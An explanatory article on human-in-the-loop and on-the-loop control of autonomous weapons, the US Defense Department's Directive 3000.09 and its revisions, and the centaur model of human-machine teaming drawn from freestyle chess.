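# The centaur model and human-on-the-loop control, from autonomous weapons to wider national security decisions

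## What "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean

Three phrases describe the usual ways armed forces divide decisions between people and machines. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can approve or stop the individual action. The phrases came from engineering and were taken up in debates about weapons that pick their own targets. Officials and scholars now also apply them to targeting software, surveillance and the command of nuclear forces. The "centaur" model, in which people direct machines and each does the part it does better, developed alongside them.

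### Control loops and kill chains

The loop is a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and observing the result. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The result of each action informs the next. Engineers call a loop "closed" when results feed back in this way and "open" when a machine carries out its instructions regardless of the result, as a toaster on a timer does. A person can perform any or all of the steps in the loop.

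Military targeting follows a longer sequence, the kill chain. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A crew finds a possible target, fixes its position and tracks it as it moves. To "target" it is to choose a weapon and get a decision to strike. The crew then engages, and assesses whether the strike worked. The assessment guides the next search, so the chain is a loop too. People and machines may divide the steps between them. For example, a drone's software can find and track a vehicle while its pilot alone decides whether to fire. When people say that a weapon has a human in the loop, they nearly always mean that a human makes the decision to engage. They may not be specifying whether a person or a machine found the target.

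### From the autopilot to the weapon

Engineers were using the phrase "in the loop" by February 1965, when Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, sorted control systems for NASA, the US space agency, into those with a human in the loop and those without. Pedelty described automation as advancing mostly by repeating three steps: engineers got a system working with a person in it, worked out how that person controlled it, and designed machinery to do the same. They could remove the person if the machinery was precise and reliable enough; otherwise the person stayed, with less tedious work and more attention to spare. An autopilot, for example, held an aircraft steady in roll, pitch and heading, while the pilot navigated and avoided storms, obstructions and other aircraft.

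In this usage, the human was in the loop because the machinery was not yet good enough to work alone, not to act as a safeguard. One of Pedelty's recommendations to NASA was headed "Replacing the human in the control loop". The later military use of the phrase nearly reverses its meaning, since officials now use it to promise that a person will stay in the loop.

Pedelty's two categories also did not separately cover a person who stands back from a working machine and steps in now and then. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to specialize in studying that role. His *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers worked first on displays and controls, then on the whole closed loop with the operator inside it, and last on computers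 that help the operator decide or that carry out the decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which belongs to the last phase, looks at how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including by supervising machines that do part of the work alone.

This was called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) gave a strict definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, after a workshop of nine specialists. The operator sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as motors). The computer can respond to new information with only "blanket authorization" from the person. The term comes from an analogy with an office manager, who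 gives general directions that staff turn into detailed actions. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from what happened, then repeats the cycle. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to stop doors that would otherwise have closed on their own.

The US Air Force applied the idea to military aircraft. In its 2009 plan, it equated supervisory control with "man on the loop" and expected people to move from being in the loop to being on it, where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the power to override. It expected this change because its planners predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the time needed to complete another four-step loop, "observe, orient, decide, and act", to millionths or billionths of a second. They also said political and military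 leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before any machine could make lethal decisions.

Most writers on weapons now repeat a three-part definition that appeared in *Losing Humanity*, a report the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch produced with a clinic at Harvard Law School in November 2012. Robots with a human "in the loop" can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those with a human "on the loop" can do so under an operator who can override them, and those with a human "out of the loop" can do so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on the last group. The categories helped its campaign because critics had been conflating such weapons with remotely piloted drones, as a writer for the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva observed at the time. Lawyers also adopted the terms. Schmitt and Thurnher's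 *Out of the Loop* called the report a "scathing critique" and credited it with starting an important debate over whether removing the human is lawful.

### What happens if the person does nothing

The three arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and in whether the person can stop the action. With a person in the loop, the system does not act until the person approves. With a person on the loop, the system acts unless the person stops it. With the person out of the loop, the system acts and the person cannot stop it.

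The Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch defensive gun, shows the difference. The US Navy first fitted it to a ship in 1980. It fires 20-millimetre rounds at missiles and aircraft that have come close, at a rate of 3,000 to 4,500 a minute. The Navy says it performs "its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions", so a single mounting carries out most of a kill chain.

Suppose a gun of this general kind had a switch with three settings. The figures are only for illustration. Its radar picks up a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the gun must open fire before the missile is within 1.5 kilometres. The missile takes 15 seconds to cross the 4.5 kilometres in between.

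On the first setting, the console shows the radar track, and the gun fires only if the officer on watch approves. The officer has 15 seconds to look at the track, decide and press a button. If the officer is talking to somebody else, the gun does not fire and the missile hits the ship.

On the second, the console shows the same track and counts down. The gun fires at zero unless the officer has pressed "hold". If the officer is distracted, the gun still defends the ship against a missile, but it will also shoot down a friendly helicopter.

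In the third setting, the officer has no button for the individual shot, and nobody judges the particular track before the gun fires. The officer chose the setting and the conditions for firing earlier, perhaps hours earlier, and people can still answer for that choice.

If the missile flies three times as fast, the 15 seconds become five, and the second setting begins to resemble the third. The officer still has a "hold" button but may not have time to decide whether to press it.

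### Approving and supervising

Approval and supervision are different jobs, even when the same officer does both at the same console. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues more generally that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it.

The clearest difference is workload. If four missiles arrive together, an officer who must approve each shot has to make four judgments in 15 seconds, while an officer who supervises has to step in only if something looks wrong. Requiring approval therefore limits how many weapons one person can run. Supervision loosens that limit, which is a large part of its appeal to armed forces, but it also tempts them to put one person in charge of many machines.

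An officer who approves actions is prompted by each request, whereas a supervisor has to notice problems that the system may not have flagged, perhaps after weeks in which nothing happened. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once, and might be unable to weigh everything relevant even with all the information. They wanted designers to make the system alert the supervisor and suggest courses of action. This helps, but supervisors then rely on the system they are supervising to warn them.

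The two arrangements also fail differently when the operator is absent, slow or overloaded, or when the radio link breaks. A weapon that needs approval holds its fire, which can let a threat through. Under supervision, the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, so a mistaken attack can go ahead. Which failure is worse depends on the target. A crew under missile attack may reasonably worry more about the weapon failing to fire, while a crew hunting for people in a town has more reason to worry about it firing by mistake.

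Approval does not remove the second kind of error, because people sometimes approve things they should not. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. US Department of Defense investigators concluded that combat stress on the crew may have played a significant part.

Two land-based defences against rockets show how limited either role can be. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide almost at once whether to give the command to fire. By the test above, this operator is in the loop. The American C-RAM, a version of the Phalanx that the United States first deployed in Iraq in 2005, is harder to classify. A US Army publication describes the operator as certifying the target, which sounds like approval. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic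 warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, describes a veto that the operator must use within half a second, and says few operators are willing to challenge the machine. This reluctance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

So the test identifies the default, but not how much thought goes into the decision. An operator with half a second to intervene is formally on the loop but in practice almost out of it. Human Rights Watch, which opposes these weapons, therefore counted those under such limited supervision as "fully autonomous", along with those under none. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots, also wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

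### What the labels attach to

The label depends on how an armed force uses a weapon at least as much as on the hardware. South Korea began testing its SGR-1 sentry robot along its border with the North in 2010. The robot could not fire without a human command, yet an engineering magazine had reported that it also had an automatic mode. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. A change in orders or software could move the same drone from one arrangement to the other.

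Whether a person is in or on the loop also depends on where the observer draws the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which slows by itself when the vehicle in front does. If the loop is the driving of the car, the driver is in it, because they steer and they switched the system on. If the loop is only the control of speed and distance, the driver is on it. Weapons raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, for example when a fighter pilot gives a general order to a group of uncrewed aircraft that then work out the details. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Department of Defense should stop assessing AI in these terms. The terms are still precise enough to use for a single, well-defined action, such as firing a gun at one missile.

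Automation, autonomy and AI are separate from the loop, though people often confuse them. Automation means that a machine performs a task a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine can operate without human direction. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes automatic from autonomous robots by their surroundings. An automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars, runs a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous one uses its sensors to adjust to an open, unstructured setting. AI is a set of techniques, including learning patterns from data, and is one way to give a machine more autonomy. None of the three fully depends on the others. The Phalanx could engage missiles by itself in 1980, long before modern AI, and a language model that drafts a target list today uses a great deal of AI but cannot fire anything.

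The loop terms began as commentators' shorthand, but officials often use them too. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military command that defends North America, told senators in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to decide fast enough. DiNapoli notes that one of the terms also appears in US nuclear policy, where a 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, instead sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched these categories to in, on and out of the loop respectively, but the match is loose because the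 directive's "autonomous" category also includes weapons that a person supervises.

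## What US policy on autonomous weapons requires of humans

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. They may do so before launch, and nobody has to approve each shot. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in January 2023. Both versions set standards for designing and testing weapons that do some or all of their own targeting, and both require two extra approvals from senior officials for some of them. Neither version uses the phrase "human in the loop" or bans any kind of weapon.

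The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons but excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. Malware that chose its own targets would need no approval under this policy. The 2023 version also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which could include software that recommends targets.

### Who selects the target

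The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

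A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if a person chooses its targets, even if it does much of the remaining work itself. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, provided crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. These missiles can be beyond anyone's control for much of their flight and still count as semi-autonomous.

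The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what its users intend it to do. A drone that can pick its own targets, but whose users always pick for it, meets both definitions.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the meaning of "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 version used but did not define. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and excludes a general class or type, such as one model of tank. If an operator points to a column of vehicles on a screen and sends drones to destroy it, the operator has selected a target group and the drones are semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model in the next valley, the drones select the targets and are autonomous. Just Security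 suggests that the word "particular" might exclude broad classes, but the definition excludes them explicitly.

### Judgment and testing

Weapons of every category must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Defense Department has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. Because the requirement concerns design and includes commanders as well as operators, the person exercising judgment may be far from the weapon and may have finished deciding before it takes off.

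The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone ordered to search one valley for an hour may not move on to the next valley, or search for a second hour, on its own. This rule is the nearest thing in the directive to continuing human control over a weapon that nobody is watching. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and give operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

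The testing rules apply even to weapons that need no senior review. Testers check the hardware and software against their specifications, then try the whole system in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior the designers did not foresee. They must also test any software changes made after the first round of operational tests, to check that no update has weakened a safety feature. For weapons that use AI, the 2023 version adds tests of whether the AI is robust and engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

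The directive calls for minimising failures, which a note added to the 2023 glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not require perfect safety or avoiding all risk by never firing.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Most autonomous weapons that are not purely defensive need approval twice, once before formal development begins and again before fielding, when the weapon is made available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior US officer) must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

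At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the commander's limits and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have adequate training, a monitoring regime must be in place, and lawyers must have completed a full review. A weapon that has passed must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. If a weapon's software changes every few weeks, somebody will often have to judge whether an update requires new reviews.

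Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that drafted the 2023 version, describes the reviews in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) as a simple checklist drawn from rules that every weapon already has to meet. If that is right, the reviews mainly add a requirement that three people near the top of the department take responsibility for the weapon.

Horowitz also stresses that research, prototypes and experiments need no senior approval. The reviews do start only when a project enters formal development, although the directive's general standards also apply to design and testing. But the definition of fielding includes the operational use of prototypes, so a unit could not use an experimental autonomous drone in combat without the second approval or a waiver.

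Outsiders cannot tell how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon, so the public does not know how many weapons have passed, failed or never been submitted.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The 2023 version exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

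- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other platforms with people present, if they fire at equipment and the attack is urgent or a "saturation" attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive than people can deal with one by one;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
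- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

The Phalanx gun falls under the exemption for ships. Horowitz supports the exemption, arguing that such defences have existed for decades and that the ordinary approval process is enough to make them safe. An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

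The case for speed is strongest when a crew will die if a weapon fires too late. The 2012 exemption for local defence covered only bases and platforms with people on them. The 2023 version extended it to uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where firing late may mean losing only equipment. It also added networked defences, in which the weapon need not be at the place it protects.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not remove the legal review. The current waiver paragraph omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver does not apply to that paragraph or the testing rules. A single senior official can now request the waiver, whereas the 2012 wording named three officials together. Congress has since addressed the notification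 of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, the revision imposed no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official article, described the core as unchanged. That description fits the overall scheme, but several details changed.

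| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapons for local defence | No senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | No senior review if the targets are "materiel" |
| Uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on them must not go on to select new targets | No equivalent rule |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | Defined; excludes classes and types |
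| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| AI | No specific rules | Ethical principles and tests of robustness |
| Most senior military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |

The 2012 policy exempted supervised guns used for local defence from senior review, unless they selected people as targets. Guns that did so were not banned, but they needed approval from senior officials. The later wording limits the exemption to "materiel", or military equipment, which keeps the same arrangement without explicitly mentioning humans. Under either version, a supervised gun may shoot down a crewed aircraft without senior review, because the aircraft is the target, even though the people in it will probably die.

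The rule on lost communications mattered more as a signal to designers. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone had to be built so that it would not start choosing its own targets if jamming cut the link. The 2023 version has no such rule, so a drone built to choose targets once it is jammed would now count as autonomous and go to senior review. Horowitz says the department wanted to revise the directive partly because of the war in Ukraine, where jamming disrupts remotely piloted drones.

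Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the drafters removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. This edit doesn't change the meaning, because the drafters also defined an operator as "a person".

### The rule that officials cite

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though officials have repeatedly said it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. But the 2012 version, then in force, let supervised weapons defend a crewed base against incoming drones without anyone approving each shot. It also set out a process for approving weapons with no supervisor.

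In June 2026, a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still claimed that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

Horowitz calls this a myth and says the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. In Horowitz's account, the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, which is different from human approval of each target. The officials confuse approval of an operation with approval of each attack. A commander always approves the mission and sends forces out, so a person is "in the loop" of the operation, but not necessarily of each attack. The official who spoke to NOTUS may have meant only that a person approves the operation. But a reader who hears that a human is always in the loop will reasonably picture someone approving each strike, which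 the directive does not guarantee.

One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile for use where communications have failed. A commander authorises force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile then uses computer vision to search for a target. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Another example is an uncrewed aircraft sent to attack enemy bombers, which fires its own missiles when it identifies one. Horowitz thinks both could satisfy the directive, because an accountable person decided to use the weapon. An autonomous tank would be harder to approve because it would encounter a greater variety of situations and targets, and Horowitz expects it to need much more human oversight. Weapons that determine whether an individual person is a lawful target would also be harder to justify than weapons that recognise ships or planes.

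Horowitz wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster and complains that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed these weapons were prohibited. The directive's text nevertheless supports his main argument, though it gives less support to one detail. He says the only difference between the future missile and today's radar-guided ones is a smarter seeker. Under the directive, there may be another difference. Today's missile is semi-autonomous if a person has selected the target or the group it belongs to, whereas a missile sent to look for any suitable target is autonomous and needs senior review. The directive also never defines human judgment, so the "informed human decision" is Horowitz's reading of it, though he is unusually well placed to interpret it.

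### Hard cases

The directive binds only US forces, but its definitions can be tried on anyone's weapons. Just Security collects several that strain them.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys radar transmitters. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous. It fairly clearly fits the 2023 definition, at least when its crew sends it to hunt for whatever radars are switched on, because "enemy radars" is a class and not a specific group. The United States would need senior review to field such a weapon against enemy air defences, because the exemption for local defence would not apply.

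Public accounts do not establish whether the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, operated autonomously in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use there against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The drone's maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Even without a data link, the drone was only semi-autonomous if it was guiding itself to a convoy that an operator had selected before the connection ended, whereas finding the convoy afterwards would make it autonomous.

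Russia's V2U drone, which it deployed in February 2025, is a simpler case if the reports are accurate. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone works without a radio link and can use AI to find, select and attack targets, which would make it autonomous, with the human out of the loop. But this description comes from Russia's enemy, and what the drone can do doesn't prove how Russian crews have used it.

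Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how much a weapon can do without an operator and still count as semi-autonomous under US policy. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. All of this was semi-autonomous as long as the drones attacked only the groups that the operators had selected. Continuing the attack after losing the signal would not have broken the 2012 rule either, because that rule forbade only the selection of new targets.

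Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but it is reportedly run with one in the loop, so its capabilities may go beyond its intended use. A US buyer could not avoid senior review merely by running it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs that review even if its crews normally use the semi-autonomous one. It is exempt only if the department does not intend to use it autonomously in any mode, and a commander who later wanted to do so would first need specific approval.

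In one hypothetical case, a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law of war.

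The swarm's classification may depend on what the operator selected. If it was the formation, that target no longer exists. If it was those particular tanks, wherever they might go, the drones have to be able to distinguish them from other tanks. A tank that averages 30 kilometres an hour can cover 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes before the launch, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. That area may well contain other tanks, and it keeps growing while the drones fly. Unless something has tracked the original tanks throughout, the drones can recognise only a type of vehicle, which is not a specific target group. On that reading, the swarm has become autonomous in mid-mission without any change to its software.

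The rule on time and area helps only partly. If the commander meant to hit the formation where it stood, the drones must break off the attack or request operator input. If the commander meant them to destroy any tanks they found in a marked area within the hour, they may be within the commander's limits, but they needed approval as autonomous weapons before launch.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

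On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. Previously, the department had to review its directives every ten years. The memorandum does not specify what should change in the directive's categories, reviews or exemptions. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is closer to human-on-the-loop control than to human-in-the-loop control.

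Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed. In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons. He added that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident abroad. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons whatever the new text contained. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the directive to mission planning.

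The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December, neither an updated directive nor any report that the department had issued one could be found in public. The department may have finished the update without announcing it, or it may be late. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, and what the rewrite changes, if anything, is unknown.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. An internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability.

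## The centaur model of dividing work between people and machines

The centaur model, in which people direct machines, takes its name from the creature in Greek myth with a human head and torso on the body of a horse. Chess players first used the word for teams of a person and a computer, and in 2015 Pentagon officials borrowed the idea to describe how they wanted US forces to fight. Directive 3000.09 had already set rules for human judgment over weapons. The centaur model added the claim that a well-designed team would outperform both people and machines working alone.

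### From freestyle chess to the Pentagon

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997. Players later tried freestyle chess, also called centaur chess, in which they could consult software before choosing each move. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament and its $20,000 prize against grandmasters and supercomputers.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, retold this story in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015 and called the amateurs' win a bigger deal than Deep Blue's, according to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015). Work was promoting the "third offset strategy", a plan to counter rivals' strengths with new technology and new ways of using it, as the United States had done with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. He thought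 the country's main advantage was the people who would use the technology.

Work had two kinds of team in mind. In one, a machine helps a person make better decisions faster. His best example was the F-35 fighter, which he described as a flying computer that gathers and analyses data and displays the results on the pilot's helmet. In the other, people fight alongside uncrewed vehicles, as in the Army's plan to fly Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones. Work wanted to keep people in these teams partly because automated systems rely on algorithms built from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy. He made exceptions for cyberattacks, jamming, attacks on satellites and very fast missiles, because he expected that machines would have to respond to these by themselves.

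He also used the chess story to answer critics. Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015) quotes him acknowledging that people feared "killer robots" and then describing freestyle chess, where the computer offers possibilities and the human uses them. But in one of his examples from that November, the human had a smaller role. He relayed a suggestion from Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, that a pilot could lead four uncrewed wingmen by turning six knobs, each of which set a task. One task was to scan a sector and launch a weapon if no friendly identification signal came back. The pilot would direct the team without approving the shot. Under Directive 3000.09, the wingman would probably count as autonomous, since "any aircraft that does not answer" is not a specific target group.

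Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, developed the idea further. He and Work had been colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Two days after the speech, Scharre wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) that teams of people and machines already played the strongest chess and would also be the strongest in battle. He made the full argument in a 2016 law-journal article, *Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation*.

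### Splitting the human's job

Scharre objects to the "false choice" between a weapon that a person controls and one that runs itself, because an attack consists of many tasks, and designers can automate some without automating the rest. A computer can aim a gun without deciding whether to fire it. He thought machines were better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, and people were better at handling complex or unexpected situations and making moral judgments. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on military human-machine teams, quotes his conclusion that "the best systems will combine human and machine intelligence".

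Scharre then separates three roles that a person can play in an attack. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon cannot work without, such as steering it. As a moral agent, the person judges whether using force is right, for example whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to bystanders. As a fail-safe, the person steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

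Suppose a pilot is steering a missile towards a bridge using a camera in its nose. A bus drives onto the bridge, and the pilot turns the missile into the river. The pilot has filled all three roles, as operator, judge of the attack and fail-safe. If the missile can steer itself but still sends back pictures and accepts an order to divert, the pilot is no longer an essential operator but can still judge the attack and stop it. If designers also remove the radio link, any judgment about the attack has to come before launch, and nobody can act as a fail-safe afterwards.

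Scharre's example is C-RAM, the gun that defends bases against rockets and mortars. Radars detect and track an incoming round. Software marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. The operator checks that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the engagement. The system aims the gun and destroys the round.

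The machine has taken over the operator's work, and the person remains mainly as a fail-safe. Little moral judgment is left to make once a shell is falling on a base, although people made such judgments earlier, when they decided to put the gun there and set the conditions for its use. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, explain that the gun could destroy targets on its own, but US doctrine required human authorisation to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre wanted designers to copy this arrangement wherever they could.

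An operator who makes more mistakes than the software might still be worth keeping. In an invented example, the software fails to recognise one friendly aircraft in 100, and an operator who looks independently misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same friendly aircraft only once in 1,000 cases, a tenth of the software's error rate alone. But if the operator approves whatever the software proposes, the rate returns to one in 100 and the operator only adds delay. Independent checking also carries a risk, because an operator who hesitates over a real rocket may let it land.

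So the case for a centaur depends on the human making different mistakes from the machine and being willing to act on a disagreement, not on the human being better than the machine.

Scharre allowed exceptions to the model. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might have some uses and that, as autonomous systems sped up the fighting, operators might increasingly have to supervise them instead of approving each engagement. The general idea still spread widely. The Defense Department's 2018 roadmap for uncrewed systems predicted that future operations would require people and uncrewed systems to collaborate, and Army and Navy plans set similar goals. Sparrow and Henschke point out that these documents could fit many relationships between people and machines, but that nearly all the examples in them put people in charge.

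### Centaurs in and on the loop

"Centaur" describes how people and machines divide tasks, while "on the loop" describes a person's ability to stop the machine. People often use the terms together, and Scharre illustrated centaurs with systems of both kinds, but one does not imply the other.

C-RAM, as Scharre describes it, is a centaur with a human in the loop. If engineers changed one line of its software so that it counted down and fired unless the operator pressed "hold", the human would be on the loop instead. C-RAM would still be a centaur because the division of labour would be the same, with the radars tracking, the computer aiming and the operator looking for friendly aircraft.

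If the engineers next take away the operator's radar screen and leave only an emergency stop, to press if the gun overheats, the operator can still stop the gun before it fires and so is formally on the loop. But the operator has no part in choosing or checking targets and no information that would help, so the system is a supervised machine and not a centaur in any useful sense.

This matters for policy because a stop button alone is enough to fulfill a promise to keep a human on the loop. A promise to build centaurs is stricter about giving the person a real job but looser about control, since it leaves open whether anybody approves the shot. Kaminski's knobs, for example, would give a pilot plenty of useful work but no say over an individual launch.

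### Does the chess analogy still hold?

In 2015, the claim about chess was stronger than the evidence for it. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) quotes Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, citing a popular theory that "a mediocre human player with a mediocre chess computer" could beat any grandmaster and any top machine. *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, a news report of another of Work's talks, describes him drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* for the claim that a person with a machine always beats a machine. A single amateur victory is not enough to prove either claim.

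In Kasparov's published account, the two amateurs who won were unusually good at directing their computers and got them to look very deeply into the positions that mattered. He concluded that a good method of working with the machine had counted for more than a strong player or a powerful computer. If he was right, the winners were mediocre only at playing chess unaided, and a military that paired people with machines without adopting a similarly good method would have had no reason to expect the same result.

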